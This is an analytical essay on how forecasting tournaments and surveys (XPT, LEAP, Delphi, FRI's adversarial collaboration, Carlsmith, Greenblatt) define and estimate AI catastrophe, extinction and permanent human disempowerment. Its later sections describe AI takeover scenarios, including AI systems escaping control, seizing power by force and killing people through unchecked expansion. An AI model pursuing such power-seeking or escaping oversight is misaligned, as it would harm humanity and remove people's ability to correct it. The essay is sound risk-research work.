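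The extinction share was even higher in an older survey. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at a conference in Oxford about several dangers. According to Hadshar's list, the answer was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and for it causing extinction. Taken literally, this leaves no chance that AI kills a billion people without causing extinction. Rounding may explain part of it, since someone who thought the probabilities were 6% and 4% could easily have written 5% for both.

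| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 | Left over | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, top fifth by reciprocal score | 1.82% | 0.088% | 1.73% | 5% |
| XPT superforecasters, all | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1.75% | 18% |
| XPT AI experts, all | 12% | 3% | 9% | 25% |
| Metaculus, 2023 | 3.99% | 1.9% (95% fall) | 2.1% | 48% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, 2008 | 5% (a billion deaths) | 5% | 0% | 100% |

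The top scorers disagreed with their colleagues mainly about extinction. One superforecaster row's extinction figure is four times the other's, but subtracting extinction from each total leaves almost the same figure for survivable disasters. Readers need both the total and the extinction forecast to see this.

The amount left over is close to the probability of a partial catastrophe, but it includes some outcomes that belong under disempowerment, such as AI systems killing half of humanity and keeping permanent control of the rest. It also excludes very large disasters that kill less than 10% of humanity. With more than 8 billion people alive, a pandemic that killed 800 million would be just under 10%.

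### What the 2025 check found

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the first XPT forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did so that July. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%.

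The AI experts were clearly less wrong on these questions, but that may not be a good reason to prefer their 3% for extinction. Over all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Experts expected more than superforecasters from both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts better for AI but worse for climate technology, where progress was slow. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50.

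The institute also compared people's short-range accuracy on these questions with their forecasts of risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the comparison supports neither the experts' figures nor the superforecasters'. The questions were also a weak test of judgment. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. An AI catastrophe would break the trend, so skill at expecting trends to continue is little evidence of skill at forecasting one.

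The underestimate of AI progress can still affect the long-range figures indirectly. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or something that changes the world as much. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's original forecasts:

| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
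|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The conditional questions did not say that AI had to be the cause, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that a typical superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their forecast to about 1%, still below the experts' unconditional forecast. Assuming AGI by 2070 reduces the ratio of the experts' forecast to the superforecasters' from about nine to six. At least for the period before 2100, most of the disagreement must therefore be about what happens after AGI arrives.

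The longer deadline has a much larger effect on the superforecasters. The institute found something similar in a later project with 22 people, half chosen because they were worried about AI and half because they were skeptical. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. For the next 1,000 years, the worried group said 40% and the skeptics said 30%. Karger took this to mean that much of the dispute is about timing. But the 1,000-year question also covered more outcomes, including a halving of the population together with a large drop in wellbeing, so the longer deadline can't be the only reason the estimates were closer.

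### Newer forecasts from LEAP

XPT's forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT came out. The best current figures for AI catastrophes come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute started in 2025. The panel has over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*, 2025). The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers and policy researchers.

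The panelists' expectations about AI have risen since the panel began. In the eighth survey, or "wave", from spring 2026, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date for that agreement, if it happens, was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

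Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about catastrophe directly. The threshold was much the same as XPT's: within five years, AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of those alive when the period began. Panelists answered for two different worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert forecasts for both, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds two figures with no scenario attached:

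| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | – |
| LEAP, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Rapid AI progress raises the forecast risk roughly fivefold for 2050 and 2100, which is the figure the institute uses in its summary, but more than twelvefold for 2030. The larger ratio is the better one for estimating how much near-term danger depends on the speed of AI progress, although both 2030 probabilities are small.

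The XPT experts' unconditional probability for 2100 was higher than the probability LEAP's experts give even when they assume rapid progress. The two groups contain different people, and expert forecasts depend heavily on whom the organizers invite, so the gap doesn't show that experts have become less worried. XPT's figure comes from 30 specialists, many of whom were interested in catastrophic risk before they signed up, while LEAP recruits from a much wider range of fields.

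Combining the two scenarios into a single forecast requires knowing how likely each is. LEAP's first wave included a similar question. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, and that 28% would choose the slow one. After readers pointed out that these are predicted shares of a vote, the institute changed its wording to make this clear. An expert could be certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" without thinking that rapid progress has a one-in-four chance, so the figures are poor weights for averaging the scenarios.

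It isn't always obvious which deaths to blame on AI. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk in each person's forecasts, and the median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to disaster. Suppose a faulty AI system reports incoming missiles, a president believes it, and the resulting war kills a billion people. One expert might count this as an AI catastrophe and another as a nuclear war, so their AI forecasts could differ even if they agree on how likely the war is.

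The institute's published highlights for Waves 8 and 9 contain no forecast of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The closest question about control is about democracy. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This falls short of permanently losing control to AI, because people would still govern those countries and might restore democracy.

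LEAP has no extinction question, so the 10% can't be split using LEAP alone. Applying XPT's extinction shares of 18% to 25% would give about 2% for extinction by 2100 in the rapid scenario, and about 8% for a catastrophe that some people survive. This assumes that the split is the same whatever the speed of progress, which is doubtful. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at physical work by 2030 and would need human labor much less, so the extinction share may well be higher.

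The institute also confuses thresholds in its own writing. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* contrasts the experts' 2% by 2050 with Dario Amodei's "25% chance of human extinction" in the next few decades. But Amodei gave 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly", and he set no deadline. Some of the apparent twelvefold disagreement comes from comparing an undefined event with a precisely defined one.

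The same post introduced a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models do their own research and update their forecasts weekly for several time horizons and severity thresholds. Fatigue isn't a constraint when models answer dozens of related questions, so it would be easy to include separate questions about the deaths of 10%, half and all of humanity. But as with the 241 models that Kauk queried, their agreement with the experts would be weak confirmation.

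### Smaller disasters and the word "or"

Smaller disasters get much higher probabilities, but questions about them tend to combine different kinds of harm. In LEAP's Wave 9, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035.

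A train crash that killed 60 people would count, and so would a cyberattack that emptied bank accounts without hurting anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panelists most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Both could cost a great deal and kill few people. The 62% is therefore an upper limit on the experts' probability of an event with 50 deaths, and the only lower limit is the much smaller chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity.

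*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, sets a much higher death threshold for its top category but keeps the same financial threshold. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing each other's ratings and reasons. The experts divided their probability for each of 24 risks among five levels of severity. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy.

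LEAP thus pairs $100 billion with 50 deaths, while the Delphi study pairs the same amount with a million deaths, 20,000 times as many. If the two halves of each pair are meant to be equally severe, at least one pair must be badly matched. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own scale, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

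The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organizations and governments carried on as usual. Among the five most severe risks, the highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and the effects of AI on inequality and unemployment. A wave of layoffs could easily cost more than $100 billion without killing a million people, so the financial threshold probably accounts for much of the probability in such cases.

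| Study and group | Deaths needed | Other harms that count instead | Time limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, experts | 50 | $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi study, dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million | Over $100 billion in losses; civilization-scale intangible harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% |
| LEAP, experts, no scenario | Over 10% of people | None | 2030 | 0.3% |
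| LEAP, experts, no scenario | Over 10% of people | None | 2050 | 2% |
| XPT, AI experts | All but 5,000 people | None | 2100 | 3% |

The Delphi study's 21.5% and LEAP's 0.3% cover almost the same years but differ by a factor of about 70. The two figures are compatible because a disaster can meet the Delphi study's threshold while being hundreds of times too small for LEAP's. The 24 Delphi figures don't add up to a total because their categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note, for example, that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

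Thresholds set in money also make forecasts of larger catastrophes hard to compare. Beside XPT's catastrophe forecasts, Hadshar lists a figure of about 14% by 2070 from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. His forecast was for AI systems seeking power in unintended ways and doing high-impact damage, for instance more than $1 trillion's worth. That could happen without any deaths, so the 14% is not a more pessimistic estimate of the same disaster.

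### Takeovers with few deaths

Defining a catastrophe by a number of deaths avoids the problem of joining outcomes with "or", but it leaves out any takeover that kills few people. Neither XPT's two questions nor LEAP's catastrophe question would count such a takeover. A threshold of 60% of humanity would also exclude it, and even a threshold of 50 deaths might.

Takeovers with many deaths do appear in the figures, mixed with disasters from which people recover. In terms of the two XPT questions,

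P(catastrophe) − P(extinction) = P(many die, control recoverable) + P(many die, control lost for good).

Neither term on the right includes a takeover in which few people die. The experts' 9% therefore covers only part of the disempowerment risk, and the rest is outside all of their answers. Nothing in the tournament shows how large either part is.

Two people could both answer 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction and still hold very different views. One might give a bloodless takeover no chance, thinking that AI systems could only take power by force. The other might give it 30%, thinking that governments are likely to hand over control gradually. The second person's total for all these outcomes would then be 42%, against 12% for the first. The Delphi study's scale would probably include a bloodless takeover as a form of authoritarian lock-in, but in the same category as a cyberattack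 that cost just over $100 billion.

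## Turning permanent loss of human control into a question that can be forecast

Governments record deaths, but nobody keeps similar records of who controls the future. A question about permanent disempowerment therefore needs its own tests for who holds power, whether the loss of control is permanent, and whether people chose it. Forecasters who interpret any of these tests differently are answering different questions.

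Suppose a parliament in 2070 still votes on every law, but AI systems draft the bills, advise the members and run the ministries. The members formally hold all the power, but the only way to find out whether they hold it in practice is for them to order something the systems advise against, and they may never do so. Control is even harder to test when people and AI work in mixed teams. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how chatbots can disempower individual users, argues that people will compete against such teams before they compete against AI agents working alone. If the teams win while expressing different values from people working without AI, important work could drift away from human values even though a person approves every decision.

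Loss of control is permanent only if humans never regain it, so nobody in 2100 could confirm from observation that it was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. They also sketch a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but they don't calibrate it or say where on it disempowerment begins.

Choice matters because people might hand over power willingly. Voters could approve AI control of monetary policy, then the courts, then defense, after decades of good results at each step. If their grandchildren can't take those powers back, humanity has permanently lost control, even if the voters were happy with the handover. Some forecasters, like the summit attendee who excluded deliberate handovers, would not call this a catastrophe.

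### A collapse threshold in place of a test for control

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into these problems in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI, and the organizers expected them to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

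The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as any one of these:

- humanity goes extinct;
- world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100;
- the human population stays below one million for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.

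The institute called the second and third "unrecoverable collapse". Both are extreme. An output of $1 trillion a year is $125 per person for eight billion people. One skeptic calculated that an economy that small implied at least 85% of humanity had died, and cut their forecast from 0.3% to 0.2% partly for that reason. A million years is also more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. The definition is precise about output, population and time, but it doesn't test who is in control.

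The concerned group's median fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI that spring rather than to anything the skeptics had said.

Another of the six had the highest forecast in the project, 65%, and lowered it to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers in which people survive, at least for a while. They tentatively put 10% on a takeover without extinction, an outcome that the question's definition mostly excludes. In the results this change looks like a fall in existential risk, but the participant had apparently not become more hopeful that humans would stay in control.

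### What happens when the event is widened

As a check, the institute also asked for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within any five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. One skeptic put the chance of this event at 1.5%, compared with 0.2% for existential catastrophe. They argued that AI would be so widespread by then that almost any disaster on that scale, except an asteroid strike, would involve it.

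At a participant's suggestion, the institute then asked about a still wider group of six very bad outcomes:

- three kinds of extinction, through people misusing AI, through deliberate action by AI, or by accident;
- a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level;
- median well-being below 4 out of 10, caused either by people using AI to do harm or by AI itself.

Well-being here means how people rate their own lives in the *World Happiness Report*, where the median country scored about 5.7 at the time.

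| Event caused by AI | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the six very bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

With the deadline fixed at 2100, widening the event from existential catastrophe to the six outcomes brings the groups' forecasts closer as a ratio but not in percentage points. The ratio falls from 167 to less than 5, while the gap grows from 20 points to 27. The gap shrinks only when the deadline moves out to 1,000 years. Karger's view that much of the dispute is about timing therefore fits the gap better than it fits the ratio.

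The two groups' figures for 1,000 years are close, but that doesn't mean they fear the same outcomes. The institute published medians for each of the six outcomes by 2100. Most of the concerned group's total is for extinction, while most of the skeptics' is for futures in which humanity survives with low well-being. The concerned group gave the three kinds of extinction about 15.5% in total and the two kinds of low well-being 3%, though medians don't add exactly. The skeptics gave extinction less than 0.1%, the fall in population 1%, and low well-being 6.5%.

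None of the survey's six outcomes is defined by whether humans keep control. One covers futures in which powerful AI is widely used, the population is intact and median well-being is above 8 out of 10. This is the best category on the list, and it would include a future in which humanity is permanently powerless but content. The concerned group gave this category 38% and the skeptics gave it 13.5%, but nobody can tell from the answers how much of either figure involves a loss of control.

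The institute did ask one question about control: by what year, if ever, did participants expect to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future"? It specified that AI would by then have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

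The 405-year difference comes mainly from what the two groups expected to happen after capable AI arrives. Skeptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. The skeptics thought people would still matter for a long time after that, because some tasks would be hard to automate, robots would lag behind software, and societies might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems. Some also expected humans and AI to merge gradually, an outcome that doesn't fit the question well.

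A median year is not a probability, but it does put a limit on one. Someone who expects displacement by 2045 presumably gives it at least an even chance by then. If the same person gives existential catastrophe 20% by 2100, then

P(displacement without existential catastrophe, by 2100) ≥ 50% − 20% = 30%.

The typical concerned participant may therefore have put more probability on displacement without extinction or collapse than on the event the project was about. The figure is rough, since the median year and the median probability may come from different people. It also isn't a forecast of disempowerment, because the question would count a world in which people happily follow AI advice and could stop whenever they liked. Several participants said they didn't necessarily see displacement as bad. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes in its summary of the project that its definition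 of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad.

### Takeovers in a growing economy

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made a more specific objection in an online exchange with the institute after the results came out. He estimated that the institute's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He saw no reason for the economy to collapse when AI took over. Instead, he expected output to grow enormously and whoever was in power to keep some humans around.

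In one of his scenarios, AI systems escape human control and seize the world by force, killing hundreds of millions or even billions of people. They then control nearly all resources but leave the survivors a tiny fraction, perhaps a billionth, out of slight kindness or for some strategic reason. The economy is so large that a billionth of it could support a huge population. Output never falls below $1 trillion, nor the population below one million, so the scenario falls outside the institute's definition.

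In another scenario, nobody fights, and AI systems gain legal rights after some negotiation. They compete in the economy and respect most human property, but because they work better and faster than people, they eventually own almost everything and hold almost all the power. Greenblatt counts this as an existential catastrophe because humanity loses most of its long-run potential, but he accepts that others may not find it so bad, since everyone alive at the time could live a full and comfortable life.

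The institute replied that it had wanted something closer to Toby Ord's definition. After interviews with experts, it could not write satisfactory criteria for a permanent dystopia or the loss of long-term potential. Its concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk, and the institute argued that the forecasts supported this for this sample.

The forecasts only weakly support that. The 32% answer on mass death suggests that many concerned participants expected a more violent future than Greenblatt did. But neither question covers a takeover in which few people die, so participants could give high answers to both and still see a large risk that neither includes. The participant who ended at 55% provides better evidence. Adding their 10% for a takeover without extinction gives a total of 65%, and the definition misses about 15% of that total, compared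 with 75% of Greenblatt's. These are only two people, but their forecasts show how much the missing share can vary.

The two sides then discussed a test based on power. A takeover would count when the AI systems in charge could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. Greenblatt added that the systems must be either unintended successors or successors that turned out badly enough that the people who appointed them wish they had chosen better ones or kept control. He regretted that the test had to be so complicated.

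The first half of this test covers both of his scenarios, but it may be too broad. Governments with nuclear weapons can already kill most of their citizens, and we don't usually say those citizens have permanently lost control of their future. Whether people can remove whoever has that power matters more. The second half brings in choice, but it depends on regret, and AI systems that controlled schools and news might ensure nobody regretted anything.

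Another possible repair is to exclude production by AI that humans do not control. The institute did this in a separate question, which asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Applying the same rule to the $1 trillion threshold would stop a boom run by AI systems from hiding a takeover, but it would also change what a growth forecast means. One concerned participant gave existential catastrophe a 1% chance if such growth occurred and almost 20% if it didn't, because growth under that definition would mean that people had kept control. Another saw rapid growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI and raised their forecast to 60% if it occurred.

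Disempowerment can also be a separate step in a longer argument. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, for instance, gave a probability for each of six premises leading to existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) compares those probabilities with the answers of a group of superforecasters. The fifth premise is that, if power-seeking AI has already caused very costly damage, the problem will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. Carlsmith gave this a 40% chance and the superforecasters gave it 5%. Multiplying the first five probabilities gives a 5.4% chance of disempowerment by 2070 for Carlsmith and about 0.5% for the superforecasters. Both figures include any takeover that kills everyone, so they don't separate disempowerment from extinction.

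The sixth premise is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it 95%, but the superforecasters gave it 40%. Carlsmith notes that this is largely a question of philosophy or ethics. A superforecaster's forecast can therefore fall by more than half at the last step without any disagreement over what will happen. This is a good reason to ask only whether people lose control and let readers decide how bad that would be.

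### Losing influence without a takeover

In Carlsmith's argument and in both of Greenblatt's scenarios, AI systems actively acquire power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI system tried to take it. It notes that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

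If AI does this work more cheaply, the need disappears. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Wages shrink as a share of income, and the state draws its revenue from AI profits instead of from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. Using the state to protect people from the economic change could backfire, because citizens who depend on government payments have less leverage over the government. All this can happen even if each AI system does what its owner asked.

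They distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy and their votes have less and less effect. Economic growth could hide this loss of influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them, and the process could end in extinction. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding the Earth to AI in a way that kills everyone, with the last deaths most likely between 2040 and 2050. Gradual disempowerment is the cause in that forecast, but the outcome is extinction, so it would count as extinction in XPT's question.

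Relative disempowerment is much harder to find in the existing questions:

| Question | Would it count a slow, prosperous loss of influence? |
|---|---|
| ESPAI, general version | Yes, if the respondent thinks it is as severe as extinction |
| ESPAI, control version | Doubtful, because people may still control each individual system |
| XPT and LEAP catastrophe questions | No, because too few people die |
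| Adversarial collaboration, existential catastrophe | No, because output and population stay high |
| Adversarial collaboration, six very bad outcomes | Only if well-being or population falls far enough |
| Adversarial collaboration, displacement by AI | Probably, along with displacement that people welcome |
| Carlsmith's six premises | No, because no AI system seeks power |

Only two questions are likely to cover a slow and permanent loss of influence. ESPAI's general version combines it with extinction, while the displacement question is answered with a year and doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones, so neither gives a probability for that loss alone.

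Some researchers doubt that the process is understood well enough to forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption, whether from regulation or technical limits, would give people time to notice what was happening and reverse it. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline in control could be too subtle to detect until people have ceded their authority. It also says the idea still needs a clear formal definition, even for military systems alone.

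### Asking how much value is lost

Another approach is to ask about the value of the future, which avoids having to define control. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons: too little technical research on AI safety, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. About 117 people received the survey and 44 replied. The median answers were 20% for the first reason and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

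Answers differed widely by employer. On the second question, the mean was 80% for respondents from MIRI and 28% for those who named another employer. The overall mean therefore depends heavily on how many people from each organization replied.

A question about lost value can cover extinction, a violent or peaceful takeover, and a voluntary handover that people later regret, without describing any of them. But nobody can observe how good the future might have been, and respondents disagreed about what "drastically" meant. In the discussion that followed, Bensinger said he would count the loss of a tenth of all reachable galaxies as an existential catastrophe, whereas Ord's definition requires the loss of most of humanity's potential. The two standards would therefore give different answers if AI systems took a tenth of the galaxies and left people the rest.

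Respondents' comments show how much this could matter. One was unsure whether to count a wonderful future that could have been even better, and said they had tried to give an answer between the two readings. Another answered 50% to the second question, partly because they included futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, and said their answer might be 15% on a narrower reading.

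Bensinger's two questions also specify causes, which removes some of the advantage. In the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems do what the people deploying them intended, so the second question might not cover it. The first would cover it only if more technical research could have prevented it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems is not enough. A question about value with no stated cause would include slow disempowerment but would still combine it with extinction.

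### A draft question

A usable question about disempowerment should describe an event, exclude extinction, and leave both value and choice out of the main probability. It could read:

> What is the probability that, on December 31, 2100, at least 5,000 people are alive and both of these statements are true?
>
> 1. AI systems direct most of the world's armed force and economic output, and no group of people could safely overrule, replace or shut down those systems within ten years.
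> 2. A fully informed observer would give humans less than a 5% chance of ever regaining that ability.
>
> If this happens, what is the probability that most adults had knowingly approved an irreversible handover? What is the probability that AI had killed more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period?

The 5,000 figure matches XPT's threshold for extinction, so a forecaster can add the probabilities of extinction and permanent loss of control without counting any future twice. The first statement is about people's power to reverse the arrangement rather than AI's power to hurt them, which avoids the problem with nuclear-armed governments. The word "safely" covers societies that have an off switch but can't use it because their farms and hospitals would fail. The second statement calls for a judgment about the chance of recovery, so nobody has to wait a million years to settle the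 question.

| Situation | Does the draft count it? |
|---|---|
| AI systems take power by force, and survivors live on a sliver of a booming economy | Yes |
| AI systems with legal rights peacefully earn most of the world's wealth | Only if people can no longer tax them or revoke those rights |
| Elections continue, but no elected government could run the country without AI systems or change what they do | Yes, if the chance of recovery is below 5% |
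| Voters knowingly approve an irreversible handover | Yes, and the first follow-up question identifies it |
| AI systems take over in 2090 and let humanity die out by 2300 | Yes, because people are still alive in 2100 |
| AI systems take over in 2070, and people regain control in 2085 | No |
| A dictator rules the world forever with an obedient AI army | No, because a human is still in control |
| A war leaves scattered survivors who can never rebuild, with no AI in charge | No |
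| AI systems take permanent control in 2120 | No |

The dictator is the most important case that the draft misses. Nearly everyone in that world has lost any say over the future, and many people would call this permanent disempowerment. It needs a separate question because AI systems that obey their owners make a dictatorship more likely but a loss of control to AI less likely. The war that leaves survivors unable to rebuild also needs a separate question, under irreversible collapse.

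The draft's 5% limit also includes some worlds that would eventually recover. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a loss irreversible. A lower limit would exclude more of these worlds, but few forecasters can reliably tell a 1% chance of recovery from a 0.1% chance.

The follow-up question about deaths can separate disempowerment from partial catastrophe, which XPT's subtraction leaves mixed. Suppose a forecaster gives 12% to a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 and 3% to extinction, like the median AI experts in XPT. Suppose they also give 8% to the draft question and think a quarter of those futures involve deaths on that scale. Of the 9 percentage points left after subtracting extinction, 2 then belong to disempowerment and 7 to partial catastrophe, less any share for irreversible collapse. Takeovers with fewer deaths, which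 XPT did not cover, add another 6 points and raise the forecaster's total from 12% to 18%.

Nobody will be able to score the forecasts soon, and if humans do permanently lose control, it isn't clear who would be free to announce it. The institute could use reciprocal scoring, as it did for XPT's long-range questions, and add questions about measurable changes over the next decade. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output, unsupervised spending by AI systems, the number of major corporate decisions they make, and workers' share of income, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. They leave open where the critical thresholds lie. If the workers' share fell to 20%, forecasters would have good reason to raise their probabilities, but they would still need to judge whether a legislature could tax the companies that received the rest.

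## Estimates of how many people would survive an AI takeover

A forecaster who uses the conditional chain multiplies the chance of an AI takeover by the chance that a takeover kills everyone. Adding the routes to extinction that involve no takeover completes the forecast:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover) + P(extinction without takeover),

where the vertical bar means "given".

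The method works only if "takeover" means the same thing in both estimates. A forecaster who counts peaceful transfers of power will probably think takeovers more likely and less deadly than someone who counts only violent ones. Multiplying the first person's probability of takeover by the second person's probability of extinction given a takeover would overstate the risk of extinction.

### Greenblatt's estimates

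In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research in September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about 25% of AI takeovers would lead to human extinction and that, on average, a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time. The average covers outcomes ranging from almost no deaths to the death of everyone.

He defines takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions and under no human group's control. He excludes cases where AI systems gain power by trading with humans and mostly keep their side of the deals, so his own scenario in which AI systems peacefully come to own almost everything probably wouldn't count.

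Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. He excludes cases in which people make an informed choice to stop existing or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. He counts people as dead if AI systems turn them into extremely different people without their consent, but not if they agree to become uploads, which are digital copies of human minds. It would therefore be extinction if AI systems rewired every living person's brain to make them approve of AI, but not if the last biological humans had all willingly uploaded themselves. XPT's population threshold would probably classify both cases the other way.

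Greenblatt considers three ways a takeover could kill people:

| Cause of death, given takeover | Chance that many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by AI systems | 25% | 15% |
| AI systems actively want to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | Not given; 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Industrial expansion is the largest danger. AI systems with effectively all power might build so much, so quickly, that they boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. Everyone would die as a by-product unless the systems had some reason to protect people. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The chance that humans are spared is therefore about 70% (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). He then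 allows for a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly. This leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

The slight motive could be kindness or trade. Aliens that AI systems later meet might reward them for having kept humans alive. Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, in which agents that cannot communicate still cooperate because each predicts what the other would do in return. When a commenter asked how much of his optimism came from each source, he said maybe 60% trade and 40% kindness.

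The number of deaths during the takeover itself depends on how strong the AI systems are. Weaker systems would have more reason to kill people who might stop them, and earlier failed attempts could also kill many. But an AI system that still needed human allies might do better by killing few people. Greenblatt considers active hostility less likely, but he thinks training could leave AI systems with strange preferences about humans, because so much of it involves humans.

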